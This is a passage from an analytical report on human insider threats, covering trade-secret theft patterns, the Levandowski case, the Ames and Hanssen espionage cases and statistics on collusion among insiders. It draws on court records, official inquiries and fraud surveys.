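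Almost three-quarters of the insiders in the 2011 sample had authorised access to the information when they took it. None relied on the privileged access of a system or database administrator. The chapter published by InformIT reports no thefts by system administrators in the whole database. Administrators may rarely want designs or customer lists, which have little value to someone outside engineering or sales. Or they may steal without getting caught, as the chapter acknowledges. An administrator can often copy files without opening them through the usual software, and may control the logs that would record the copying. Court cases cannot show which explanation is correct, so CERT's theft patterns describe ordinary users with legitimate access and reveal almost nothing about privileged ones.

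Hanley and colleagues found that insiders used work email in 30% of the 50 cases, removable media such as CDs and thumb drives in 30%, and remote network access in 28%. Ten insiders carried data out on laptops, and three used file transfers over the internet. Some used more than one channel, including nearly half of those who used email. Some sent the files to a personal account first. Others didn't take that precaution, including one who emailed his old company's confidential information to two future supervisors before he started the new job.

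Only four cases involved removing paper or other physical items, but this figure is bound to be low because the researchers picked cases with technical traces. The other percentages are dated. Thieves in the sample mostly used CDs before 2005 and thumb drives or external drives afterwards, and the study came too early to capture much use of cloud storage.

### How theft differs from sabotage

Thieves of intellectual property usually still have authorized access when they steal. Three-quarters of the thieves in the 2011 sample were current employees, compared with 41% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study. Where researchers knew the time of the theft, 78% of the thieves acted during working hours, while most of the sabotage took place outside them. Closing accounts promptly when employees leave would have stopped many of the saboteurs, but it does not stop someone who copies files before resigning.

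Anger was also much less visible. The researchers found signs of dissatisfaction in 23% of the thefts and a grievance in 85% of the sabotage cases. Part of this gap probably comes from the sources. The sabotage study drew on interviews, while the theft models relied mainly on court records and news reports, and a prosecutor trying to prove the theft of a trade secret has little reason to record that the defendant had been denied a promotion. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it makes 23% an unreliable measure of how many thieves were unhappy.

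Most saboteurs wanted the damage to hurt the victim, though they often hid their identity. A thief does best if nobody ever notices the theft, and because copying leaves the original in place, the company may see no sign of it. One company learned of a theft only when employees saw a former colleague at a trade show, demonstrating a slightly altered version of the company's product.

The share of thieves who tried to hide what they were doing was 12% in the 50-case study, 31% in the 2011 revision and 93% in the study of foreign beneficiaries. Much of the difference comes from how concealment was defined. Hanley and colleagues counted cases with clear information about a method of concealment, such as encrypting the stolen files, whereas Collins and colleagues included lying in exit interviews and deleting files. Thieves who work for a foreign buyer may also have more to hide.

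### Anthony Levandowski and Google

Levandowski co-founded Google's self-driving car project, Chauffeur, which later became Waymo. He left in January 2016 and started Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought that August for $680 million, according to Fortune (2017). Court records document his departure unusually well, but it is still hard to decide which of CERT's types he belongs to.

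The facts of the downloads are fairly clear. *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty*, a March 2020 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes his proposed plea agreement. On 11 December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files from a password-protected Google server, and about three days later he moved them to his own laptop. Between October 2015 and January 2016 he also downloaded files from Google Drive, the company's shared document store, including an internal update on the project's progress. He admitted taking the update to benefit himself and Uber, and opening it after he resigned.

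Much of this fits the Entitled Independent. He had worked on the project for about seven years and took material from his own field in his last months at the company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, staff could get an account on the design server by emailing its administrator. He would therefore have needed no accomplice to reach the files.

The planning fits the Ambitious Leader better. According to FindLaw, prosecutors alleged that he began forming competing companies almost three years before he left, and that he was discussing a sale to Uber in the autumn of 2015, before the large download. In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the evidence showed he and Uber had made plans together both before and after his departure. However, the prosecutors' summary of the plea mentions no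 colleague who helped him take files, so the recruitment that defines the type is missing.

The engineer could even be the recruit rather than the leader, since CERT's model allows the leader to be an outsider. According to Fortune (2020), the civil suit produced evidence that Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, used the acquisition to lure the engineer away from Google. But luring an engineer away is different from asking him to steal, and the summary of the plea contains no claim that anyone at Uber asked for the files.

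How a case is classified also depends on which record the researcher codes. Levandowski faced 33 counts and pleaded guilty to one, which concerned the project update. He accepted that the loss was up to $1.5 million, and urged the judge to reject the "sinister narrative" that he had stolen secrets worth billions. Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison and called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. A coder who looked only at the conviction would record one document and probably an Independent, while one who accepted the prosecutors' wider account would record thousands of files, years of preparation and probably a Leader. If a case this well documented can be coded either way, CERT's coders must have faced similar choices with much less to work from.

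### The case for more than two pathways

In *The prince of insiders*, Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024) argued that there is no standard route to theft. They collected 86 cases from court documents, nearly all from the United States and most from 2004 to 2018. They coded the cases for about 40 kinds of behaviour and event, including downloading files, seeking other work, travelling abroad and getting arrested.

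The researchers looked for pathways by putting the events of each case in order and counting how often each kind of event directly followed each of the others. They compared these counts with what they would expect if the events were unrelated. They then drew a diagram with an arrow for each pair that occurred much more often than expected.

The order of events varied. Insiders approached a competitor directly before overseas travel in four instances and directly after it in five. Many insiders stayed with the company after the first theft and stole again, and some had joined it intending to steal. Others photographed their screens, which software that tracks file copying would not record. Several gave presentations to audiences that included competitors or potential buyers.

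Some of these findings correct CERT's picture, especially those about the insiders who stayed. There was already some evidence of this in CERT's own data, since 29% of the thieves in the 2011 revision started stealing more than a month before leaving. But the description of someone who copies everything in his last few weeks fits the Independents much better than it fits a person who sells secrets for years. The samples may also differ. Whitty and colleagues found many of their cases by searching the US Department of Justice's website for trade secret thefts, and federal prosecutors may be particularly interested in thefts that involve foreign buyers, which would make overseas travel look more typical than it is.

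The conclusions are stronger than the statistics support. The transitions that Whitty and colleagues cite each rest on three to six occurrences. With about 40 kinds of event there are some 1,600 possible pairs, so a few rare ones will look strong by chance. The method also links only two events at a time. If A often precedes B and B often precedes C, it doesn't follow that any insider did all three. Whitty and colleagues warn about this, but then describe a path from printed documents through misuse of systems to unauthorised access and back to digital storage.

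What the paper counts as intellectual property is also a problem. The one case it describes at length is that of a medical facility employee who photographed personal records so that his accomplices could steal from military personnel and veterans. CERT would class that as fraud. If the sample contains many such cases, some of the additional pathways may describe fraud rather than theft of intellectual property.

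Whitty and colleagues also argued that these thieves tend to be charming and manipulative, not disgruntled. They had ChatGPT-4 rate quotations from 29 insiders on a questionnaire for Machiavellianism, or cynicism and a readiness to manipulate others. The insiders averaged 3.82, compared with 3.35 for the general population. However, the quotations came from documents about people accused of deceiving their employers, which would make almost anyone look manipulative. A fair comparison would need quotations from similar employees who had done nothing wrong. The researchers also did not examine stressors, so their study provides little evidence about how many of the thieves were disgruntled.

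### Categories or illustrations

Two types drawn from 48 cases could still be real categories. If they are, independent readers should sort the same cases the same way, and the groups should differ in ways their definitions don't already guarantee. CERT published no test of whether independent readers agree, and it moved the foreign cases from one type to the other between 2011 and 2013.

The second condition is not clearly met either. Leaders planned more, but recruiting people into a scheme requires planning, so this difference comes largely from the definition. Dissatisfaction is a better test, because nothing in the definition of a Leader rules it out. It appeared in nine of the 27 Independents and two of the 21 Leaders. If the two types were alike, groups this small would still show a gap at least that wide about one time in twelve by chance. To the extent that anyone measured the sense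 of ownership, the difference was the opposite of the one expected.

The types are therefore better read as illustrations of two common ways a theft can develop, and one case may contain parts of both. Sorting cases by type makes little practical difference, since CERT recommends its countermeasures for both. The model's link between access and accomplices is more useful. If it is right, thefts from companies that divide access finely should involve more people and take longer to prepare than thefts from companies where one engineer can open everything. Researchers could test that prediction without having to classify anyone as entitled or ambitious.

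## Senior spies: why Ames and Hanssen lasted so long

Espionage by a trusted official means that someone with authorised access to a state's secrets passes them to a foreign power and carries on working. He needs the theft to go unnoticed for as long as he keeps his job, whereas an engineer who copies designs on his way to a competitor needs only a few weeks. The foreign power wants more secrets, so the official steals repeatedly, and his buyer has good reason to help him avoid suspicion. Aldrich Ames of the CIA spied for almost nine years, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI did so in three periods spread over more than twenty, even though a long career of theft should make a spy easier to catch by giving his employer years to notice something.

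Both men worked in counterintelligence, which tries to find and stop foreign spies, and both sold the names of Soviet officials who were secretly helping the United States. They were senior more because of their access than their rank. Ames never rose above GS-14, one grade below the top of the general federal pay scale, and Hanssen's highest post was unit chief at FBI headquarters.

Official inquiries reconstructed both cases in unusual detail. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), relied heavily on a report by the CIA Inspector General, whose staff interviewed more than 300 people and spoke to Ames several times. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), drew on more than 200 interviews, including long ones with Hanssen. Both inquiries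 give a better idea of what the insiders were thinking than the work of the CERT and Secret Service team, which interviewed only one of its 49 saboteurs. However, Ames and Hanssen spoke after pleading guilty and had reason to present themselves well.

### Aldrich Ames at the CIA

In September 1983 the CIA put Ames in charge of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, which gave him access to its operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. A supervisor at his previous post in Mexico City had recommended that he be assessed for alcohol abuse, but nobody told his new managers. From 1984 he also had permission to meet Soviet embassy officials in Washington and judge whether the CIA might recruit them.

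Ames used that permission as cover. A divorce settlement had left him with about $46,000 in payments and debts. On 16 April 1985 he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy for the senior officer of the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service. In it he offered details of two or three cases and asked for $50,000. He later said he had meant to do this once. The KGB paid him in May. On 13 June, unprompted, he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He had carried five to seven pounds of paper out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the CIA no longer checked packages. He chose those sources partly because they were the people best placed to expose him.

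The CIA began to hear of arrests that autumn. By the end of 1986, as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had failed or run into trouble, and Soviet authorities eventually executed ten of the agents. *Ames Case Prompts Key CIA Meetings* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported a wider count from the CIA Inspector General: up to 34 paid agents identified and 55 operations exposed.

Ames did little to hide the money. Between April 1985 and November 1993 his take-home pay came to $336,164, and he spent at least $1,397,300, about four times as much. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington and bought two Jaguars in three years. Colleagues in Rome, where he served from 1986 to 1989, talked openly about his spending, and one supervisor remembered him as drunk about three times a week. After one embassy reception he passed out in the street and woke up in hospital. Nobody recorded the spending or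 the drinking in his personnel or security file. He let people think that his Colombian wife, Rosario, came from a rich family, and most believed it.

Ames also passed two polygraph tests. A polygraph records responses such as breathing and sweating while a person answers questions, and the examiner looks for reactions that may indicate a lie. In May 1986 Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He said he was worried about the Soviets approaching him in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who studied the charts in 1993 thought nobody had resolved this reaction, and saw further signs of deception on questions about disclosing secrets.

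In April 1991, Ames reacted to a polygraph question about hidden contacts with foreigners, and the examiner ended the session. Four days later a different examiner repeated the test, saw no reaction and passed him. The first examiner wrote in the file that he or she was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". The examiner did not have the results of a background investigation that the CIA had finished on the day of the first session. In it, coworkers described Ames's cash purchase of his house, and one said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy.

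The polygraph tests probably did some harm. Ames said that passing in 1986 gave him confidence, and his pass in 1991 made the investigators less suspicious of him.

### Why the search took so long

The CIA realised early on that something was badly wrong, but the losses had several possible explanations. One was Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who had begun working with the KGB at about the same time as Ames. By mid-1988 investigators had counted 16 lost agents. Howard certainly knew about three of them and might have known about another seven, but he could not have known about the remaining six, which suggested another cause. That cause could still have been technical, and for much of 1987 they investigated whether a Marine guard had let the KGB into the embassy in Moscow.

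The KGB encouraged the confusion. Ames's handlers admitted to him that arresting so many agents at once had put him in danger, and the KGB then spent years trying to divert attention from him. It spread the word that Howard was to blame, and it used agents it had already arrested to suggest that they were alive and safe. In 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that five of the cases had failed because the agents or the CIA had been careless.

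The CIA's own effort was small. The team it set up in October 1986 had four members, none chosen for investigative or financial training, and it never drew up a formal list of suspects. In 1988 the only investigator assigned to the losses began a year-long inquiry into another employee, who was spending far more than his salary. The money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. A colleague reported Ames in November 1989. Ames's money also seemed to come from his wife's family, an explanation the same investigator had recently seen prove true in the earlier case.

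The tip about Ames was very specific. The colleague knew that he had had little money before Rome, that Rosario's family was not wealthy and that Ames had known about the lost agents. The investigator soon found no record of a mortgage on the house, and the Treasury supplied details of three large cash transactions. Then he left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. When he returned, the CIA assigned him other leads. In July 1991 an officer in Bogotá, relying on very limited information, reported that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable. The CIA put the inquiry on hold that autumn.

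A joint CIA and FBI unit, formed in 1991, started with the people who had access instead of with the individual cases. It identified 198 CIA employees with access to the lost operations and chose 29 for priority attention. In 1992 it obtained Ames's bank and credit card records. FBI field office files showed many unreported meetings with Sergey Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat he was supposedly assessing, and many of his bank deposits matched the dates of those meetings. Until then, investigators could not rule out that his wife Rosario's family really was rich, or that he was smuggling emeralds or drugs from Colombia. The matching dates made such explanations very hard to believe.

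Both parts of this evidence had existed since 1986. The Treasury had records of cash deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986. The FBI knew at the time that Ames was meeting Chuvakhin without filing the required reports, and it asked the CIA for the reports two or three times before dropping the matter. About six years passed before anyone compared the deposits with the meetings.

Accounts differ on what identified Ames. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the joint unit was relatively certain it was him by October 1992, mainly because of the bank records. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* that information from a former Communist intelligence officer let the FBI focus on him in May 1993. Both could be right, since the dates are consistent with the informant confirming a suspicion that the bank records had already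 raised. The FBI then tapped his phone, found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá in his rubbish and copied incriminating files from his home computer. It arrested him on 21 February 1994, shortly before he was due to travel to Moscow on CIA business.

### Robert Hanssen at the FBI

Hanssen's personal life gave colleagues much less reason for concern than Ames's did. He had six children, attended mass daily and held strong anti-Communist views. He had no drinking, drug or gambling problem, and his spending did not stand out at work. The Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that greed, ideology and career disappointment either did not apply to him or did not fully explain his spying. Low self-esteem, a lifelong fascination with espionage, a conviction that he could get away with it and the money seem to have mattered more.

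Hanssen first spied for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, from November 1979 to the spring of 1981, and it paid him at least $21,000. He stopped after his wife, Bonnie, found him in the basement with a message from the GRU. He played down what he had done, and said he confessed to a priest, who told him he need not turn himself in.

In October 1985 Hanssen volunteered to the KGB under the name "Ramon Garcia". Over the next six years he delivered thousands of pages of classified documents, including plans for nuclear war and the names of Soviet officers working for the FBI. The KGB paid him at least $500,000 in cash and three diamonds. He broke off contact in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new search for spies.

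Hanssen's third period of spying ran from July 1999 until his arrest in February 2001. The three periods total a little over nine years, about as long as Ames spied without a break. Hanssen's career looks much longer because of the gaps between periods, and stopping when the danger rose may have helped him avoid being caught.

Hanssen was not always careful. In July 1993 he approached a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building, said he was an FBI agent and tried to hand over a package. The officer refused it, and the Russian government protested to Washington. The FBI opened an investigation but failed to identify Hanssen, who followed the case on the FBI's own computer system.

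In his last period of spying, Hanssen watched for danger by repeatedly searching a newer system, Automated Case Support, which the FBI had used for its case files since 1995. He searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. He could hardly have given an innocent explanation for those searches. The system could record who had searched for what, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone had made an allegation, so they were no threat to him as long as nobody suspected him.

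William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, led a commission after Hanssen's arrest. It concluded that Hanssen could reach case files "freely and without detection", according to Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002). The commission also found that the FBI had failed to restrict about 500 sensitive cases properly and had violated a presidential order requiring employees to disclose their finances, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*.

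During Hanssen's 25-year career, the FBI never gave him a polygraph test or asked him to complete a financial disclosure form. It reinvestigated his background once, in 1996, and left several warning signs unresolved. He felt safe enough to deposit KGB cash in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. From 1995 he spent six years as the FBI's liaison at the State Department without receiving a written performance evaluation.

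### The wrong suspect

After Ames's arrest, the FBI still had unexplained losses and reports of a mole who had done even more damage. It decided early on that the mole worked at the CIA, and it came to focus on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who was innocent.

The Justice Department's Inspector General did not name Kelley but examined the investigation in detail. Choosing him as the lead suspect was understandable given what the FBI knew at the time. The long investigation that followed produced no conclusive evidence, but the squad read his ambiguous behaviour as suspicious and lost some of its objectivity. Several senior managers doubted that he was the right man, yet the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that expressed no doubt and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into one of its own employees during this search.

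Loyalty to the FBI was probably one reason, and poor records were another. When an earlier FBI task force tried to list everyone who had known about two KGB officers whom the Soviets had arrested, it failed because too many people had seen the files and nobody had kept track. The CIA could produce such lists. In 1993 the joint unit's final report named about 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations but included no comparable list for the FBI. The CIA's better records may have helped to draw suspicion towards it, because they gave investigators names to consider.

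The investigation of an innocent man also influenced Hanssen. In the spring of 1999 he came across it while searching the case system, and within a day he had learned the CIA suspect's name. He told the inquiry that he contacted the Russians again partly to warn them and "save" the man, although he also had heavy debts and wanted about $100,000. The first explanation flatters him, and he could have protected the man more directly by confessing.

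In late 2000 the FBI obtained evidence pointing to Hanssen in a file from a Russian source. It lured him back to headquarters with a senior post in computer security, watched him and arrested him on 18 February 2001, after he left a package for the Russians. The FBI later exonerated Kelley.

### Missing signs and discounted ones

| | Ames | Hanssen |
|---|---|---|
| Years active | April 1985 to February 1994 | 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001 |
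| Signs people saw | Unexplained wealth, heavy drinking, unreported meetings, reactions on two polygraph tests | Repeated security breaches, unexplained cash at home |
| Who knew or suspected | His wife knew by 1992; a colleague reported his wealth in 1989 | His wife found out in part in 1981; his brother-in-law reported suspicions in 1990 |
| Control that should have worked | Comparing reported meetings with FBI records; checking his finances | Reviewing computer logs; requiring financial disclosure |
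| What ended it | Bank deposits that matched meetings, and apparently a Russian informant | A file from a Russian source |

The FBI never collected most of the strongest evidence against Hanssen. Nobody examined his search history or asked about his bank accounts. The CIA, by contrast, had strong evidence about Ames, but several people separately decided that each piece had an innocent explanation.

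Some signs of trouble with Hanssen reached his superiors. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, who was also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck reported this and other worries to a supervisor in Chicago, who did nothing. Wauck and the supervisor remember the conversation differently, but the Justice Department's Inspector General believed Wauck had provided enough information to justify a follow-up. Later, while Hanssen was working at the State Department, FBI specialists discovered he had tried to install password-breaking software on his work computer. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and the FBI took no action.

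The evidence that managers overlooked such things because of the men's rank is weaker than it looks. Ames's superiors did not hold him in high regard. By 1989 the head of the Soviet division wanted him out, yet Ames somehow returned to the division. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed group membership rather than seniority. Once an officer had got through training, the polygraph and a posting abroad, colleagues accepted him as a "member of the club" and stopped questioning his fitness.

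The best test would be how the CIA treated junior staff who showed the same signs. Howard offers a rough comparison. The CIA hired him in 1981 and dismissed him after a polygraph session in 1983, before he took up his first foreign post. Ames, with more than twenty years of service, also did badly on parts of his tests but kept his job. However, Howard had made damaging admissions during his session, and Ames had admitted nothing. The employee with the inherited money complicates the comparison further, because he had a good explanation and still lost his access to sensitive operations, while Ames had a false one and kept his. The CIA seems to have been more inconsistent than deferential.

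Seniority did help both men in another way, by giving them broad access and little supervision. Hanssen told the inquiry that he found a supervisory post in the Soviet Analytical Unit "overwhelmingly attractive" because of what it would let him see. Ames's job gave him a reason to walk into a Soviet embassy, a visit that a clerk would have found much harder to explain.

Misconduct was also so common at the CIA that Ames's drinking would not have set him apart from many of his colleagues. In a related inquiry in 1988, an investigator reviewed 90 employees of one office and picked out ten suspects, but complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that no one stood out.

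### How typical they were

The Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) was set up in response to another long-serving spy, John Walker of the US Navy. Since 1987, it has maintained a database of Americans who committed espionage. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) used its files on 173 people, drawn largely from open sources, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the series to 2015.

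Walker lasted about as long as Hanssen. He had spied for 20 years when the FBI caught him in 1985, as Herbig's later report recounts. He was a cryptographer, so a spy did not need a high position to last that long. Ames, Hanssen and Walker all had routine access to material that a foreign service badly wanted.

Ames had the more familiar motive. He was in debt and wanted money, and he kept spying because there was plenty more to be had. He had no strong grievance against the CIA when he started, although he had received a poor review in the 1970s. Hanssen is harder to categorize. Neither man resembles the spies with divided loyalties highlighted in the 2008 study, although Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reports that 65% of the spies in that study were native-born Americans.

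Ames and Hanssen are poor guides to the average spy, because they became famous for the exceptional damage they did. Even the wider database can include only known spies, and it records how long they lasted before being caught. Counting spies who retired undetected would lengthen the average.

### Reforms, and the case of Manuel Rocha

The Senate committee wanted the CIA to bring back random searches of people leaving its buildings, stop employees from downloading classified files to disks, and keep an automated record of who had access to what. The CIA had introduced spot checks in the late 1970s but soon dropped them because they inconvenienced staff. Congress also passed counterintelligence legislation, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *Oversight Over Intelligence Activities* (1995), called the most significant ever.

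The CIA Inspector General thought that 23 officials should be held responsible for the failures in the Ames case, but the CIA's director reprimanded only 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Sharply Rebukes CIA in Ames Case* (1994).

The FBI had applied few of the lessons of the Ames case when Hanssen began his last period of spying. After 1994, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random polygraph tests, but the FBI's leaders refused, largely out of a reasonable concern that innocent employees would fail. Five years after Ames's arrest, Hanssen could resume spying without facing a polygraph test, a financial disclosure form or a routine review of his computer searches.

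His own arrest led to more changes. By June 2003 the FBI had created a separate Security Division, added a polygraph test to its five-yearly reinvestigations and introduced random tests. But more than two years after the arrest, the financial disclosure programme had not started, and the Justice Department's Inspector General found that the case system was still insecure. The FBI replied that improving it "would not be a smart business decision" because a replacement was on the way.

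The FBI also loosened its controls under pressure from other work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, only months after Hanssen's arrest, senior FBI officials often lifted restrictions on the case system because these were apparently slowing the investigation. The Webster commission found that they did so essentially without consulting the security branch, according to Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002). Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002) describes the commission's broader finding that agents saw security work as a threat to their careers.

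It is hard to say how well the reforms would have worked against Ames and Hanssen. Ames said he might not have started had he known that a polygraph was coming the following year, and Hanssen named financial disclosure as the measure most likely to have stopped him. Convicted spies have an interest in blaming lax security, but these claims are plausible because both men paid close attention to the risk of getting caught. The case for the polygraph rests almost entirely on deterrence. It twice failed to catch Ames, who spied for about as many active years at an agency that used it as Hanssen did at one that did not.

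Manuel Rocha outlasted and outranked both Ames and Hanssen. He served on the National Security Council, which advises the president, in 1994 and 1995, and was US ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002. The Justice Department said in *Former U.S. Ambassador and National Security Council Official Charged* that he had secretly acted for Cuba for decades. Prosecutors dated his clandestine work to 1981, according to Salomon and Mustian's *Former US ambassador sentenced to 15 years in prison*. An undercover FBI employee met him before his arrest. In April 2024 he pleaded guilty, and a judge immediately sentenced him to 15 years, the maximum for the offences.

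Rocha's case is only a partial test of the reforms. WLRN noted in *Manuel Rocha sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) that the plea agreement left many questions unanswered. Without a trial, prosecutors did not have to explain how he had passed his vetting or who had missed what. He also worked for the State Department, while most of the changes described above applied to the CIA or the FBI. Many of the measures prompted by Hanssen were still unfinished when Rocha's time as ambassador ended in 2002, so they had little chance to catch him in office. The reforms that followed the Ames case had more time to do so. Rocha joined the National Security Council in the year of Ames's arrest, and by the time the government made him an ambassador, he had been working for Cuba for almost two decades.

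## Collusion: when several insiders act together

Collusion occurs when an insider knowingly cooperates with another insider or an outsider to cause harm. Ames and Hanssen both colluded with Soviet intelligence, but neither had a colleague who knowingly helped him. An insider working with an outsider still has only his own access, whereas two insiders can combine theirs, and one of them may be the person whose job is to check the other's work. However, each has to trust the other to keep quiet.

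### What counts as collusion

People sometimes make a crime possible without knowing about it. *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examined 62 serious crimes by employees. In one of them, a guard at an armoured-car company in Chicago persuaded the two employees on duty with him to leave the premises. He then entered the vault with six accomplices and escaped with $4.3 million. The two employees apparently did not know what he planned, so only the accomplices colluded with him.

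An insider who borrows a colleague's password can appear to have help when he has none. A bank manager in the same collection told his tellers that he needed their terminals and identification numbers, then used them to hide illegal transfers. Hoffman and colleagues classed the case as the work of one man, but an investigator who relied only on the names on the transactions could mistake it for a conspiracy.

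Separation of duties can still stop an outsider who colludes with only one insider, because the outsider can supply money, tools or a buyer but not a second employee's approval. Of the 32 crimes in the RAND data that insiders and outsiders committed together, 24 involved only one insider.

Obedience to a superior is harder to classify. The bank manager's tellers did not question his authority, but suppose one had suspected something. If she thought he was cutting corners, she knowingly broke a rule about sharing credentials but did not knowingly help him steal. If she was fairly sure he was stealing and gave him her number because she feared for her job, she colluded, even though she gained nothing and her fear might reduce her guilt.

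A teller who suspects theft and takes care not to find out falls between these two cases. A strict reading of the definition excludes her because she only suspects the theft and doesn't know of it. A reasonable working test is to count her as a colluder if the truth would not have surprised her. Researchers can rarely apply that test, because case files seldom record what a subordinate believed. Their counts of conspirators probably depend a good deal on whom the investigators decided to blame.

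What the teller knows or suspects makes little difference to the bank at the time, since nobody independent checks the transfer either way. It matters more afterwards, because a teller who suspected something could tell an auditor about it.

### How common it is

Collusion seems to be rare in sabotage. Only three of the 62 RAND crimes were vandalism, and lone insiders committed two of them. In the third, two employees at a commercial nuclear plant damaged fuel to draw attention to what they considered poor safeguards, then held a press conference. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that many lone insiders felt an anger that neither coworkers nor outsiders could share. That fits the grievances in CERT's sabotage cases, although the Akhter twins did share a grievance.

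Insiders have more reason to cooperate in theft than in sabotage, because they can divide the proceeds. Even so, fewer than a fifth of the intellectual property thefts that CERT used to build its two-pattern model involved more than one insider.

RAND's cases were mostly serious thefts from banks, armoured-car companies, museums, post offices and military stores. Hoffman and colleagues chose them as stand-ins for crimes at nuclear sites, which had been too few to study on their own. According to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

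Of the 62 crimes, 32 involved outsiders, 12 were conspiracies among insiders only, and 18 were the work of one person. Eight of the crimes with outsiders also involved more than one insider, so insiders cooperated with each other in 20 crimes, or 32%.

The researchers drew partly on an older RAND collection of 121 sophisticated, high-value crimes, 36 of them by insiders, and on material about "task force" crimes, meaning those complex enough to need a team. Their sample therefore overrepresents teams and can't be used to estimate how often insiders collude in general. The researchers also dropped 35 of their first 97 cases, 13 of them because the victims, mostly banks and armoured-car companies, would not cooperate. They called their results purely descriptive.

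The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done a similar study in 1980. In *Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities from Insiders*, Mullen, Davidson and Jones gathered 115 cases of theft and sabotage and rated the victims' safeguards as strong or weak. They found 34 conspiracies, which could include outsiders. Conspiracies made up 18 of the 45 cases under strong safeguards (40%) and 16 of the 70 under weak ones (23%).

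A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in twenty. It fits the prediction from CERT's theft model that thieves need more partners where a company divides access more finely. But strong safeguards might also produce this pattern by stopping people who act alone, without making anyone more likely to recruit partners. Mullen and colleagues cautioned that insiders who escaped detection may differ from those in the study.

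### The fraud examiners' survey

The largest collection of cases with data on accomplices comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on an online survey that ACFE members answered between July and September 2025. Each member described the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024 in which an insider defrauded their own organisation. The investigation had to be complete, and the member had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The survey drew 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable, from 143 countries and territories.

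This design has an advantage over CERT's because a case needs no conviction to enter the survey. Victims had referred only 54% of the cases to law enforcement, so the survey covers many frauds that CERT's corpus would miss.

The results by number of perpetrators rest on 2,054 cases.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Lower quartile of loss | Median loss | Upper quartile of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
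| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

More than one perpetrator was involved in 49% of the cases, but this figure counts people outside the organisation. Fellow employees made up 48% of the co-conspirators, vendors 29% and customers 11%, so the share of frauds in which two or more insiders colluded must be well below 49%.

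Asking examiners for their *largest* case probably inflates the figure as well. An examiner who has investigated four small thefts by individuals and one large fraud by a ring would report only the ring, although rings account for just a fifth of her cases. This effect could be strong, since 29% of the respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years. The share also ranged from 33% to 72% between regions and was lowest in Western Europe and in the United States and Canada, so the overall percentage depends partly on where the respondents work.

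The collections count different things, as this comparison shows.

| Collection | Cases | Who counts as a partner | Share with collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACFE, fraud | 2,054 | Anyone | 49% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, serious crimes | 62 | Anyone | 71% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, serious crimes | 62 | Another insider | 32% |
| Mullen and colleagues, theft and sabotage | 115 | Anyone | 30% |
| Moore and colleagues, theft of intellectual property | 48 | Another insider | 19% |

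In the two small samples that counted only partners who were also insiders, between a fifth and a third of cases involved collusion. These sources offer no better general estimate.

### Do more perpetrators cause larger losses?

ACFE suggests that collusion probably increases losses, partly because people working together can get around controls. This is plausible, but the survey cannot establish it.

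The size of the target could determine the size of the group, rather than the reverse, because a scheme to steal $2 million may need several people while one to steal $5,000 does not. Investigators also have more reason to keep looking after a large loss. An inquiry into a cashier who took $3,000 may end when she confesses, but examiners looking for a missing $3 million will go through everyone's email and are more likely to find whoever helped.

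Other differences between the cases could also explain why groups show larger losses. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with about $50,000 for ordinary employees. If executives more often involve other people in their frauds, groups would show larger losses even if the accomplices added nothing. The type of fraud could have the same effect. More than half of the financial statement frauds, in which someone falsifies the company's accounts, involved several people, and these frauds had a median loss of $1 million. ACFE measures that loss by the size of the misstatement, not the amount of money stolen.

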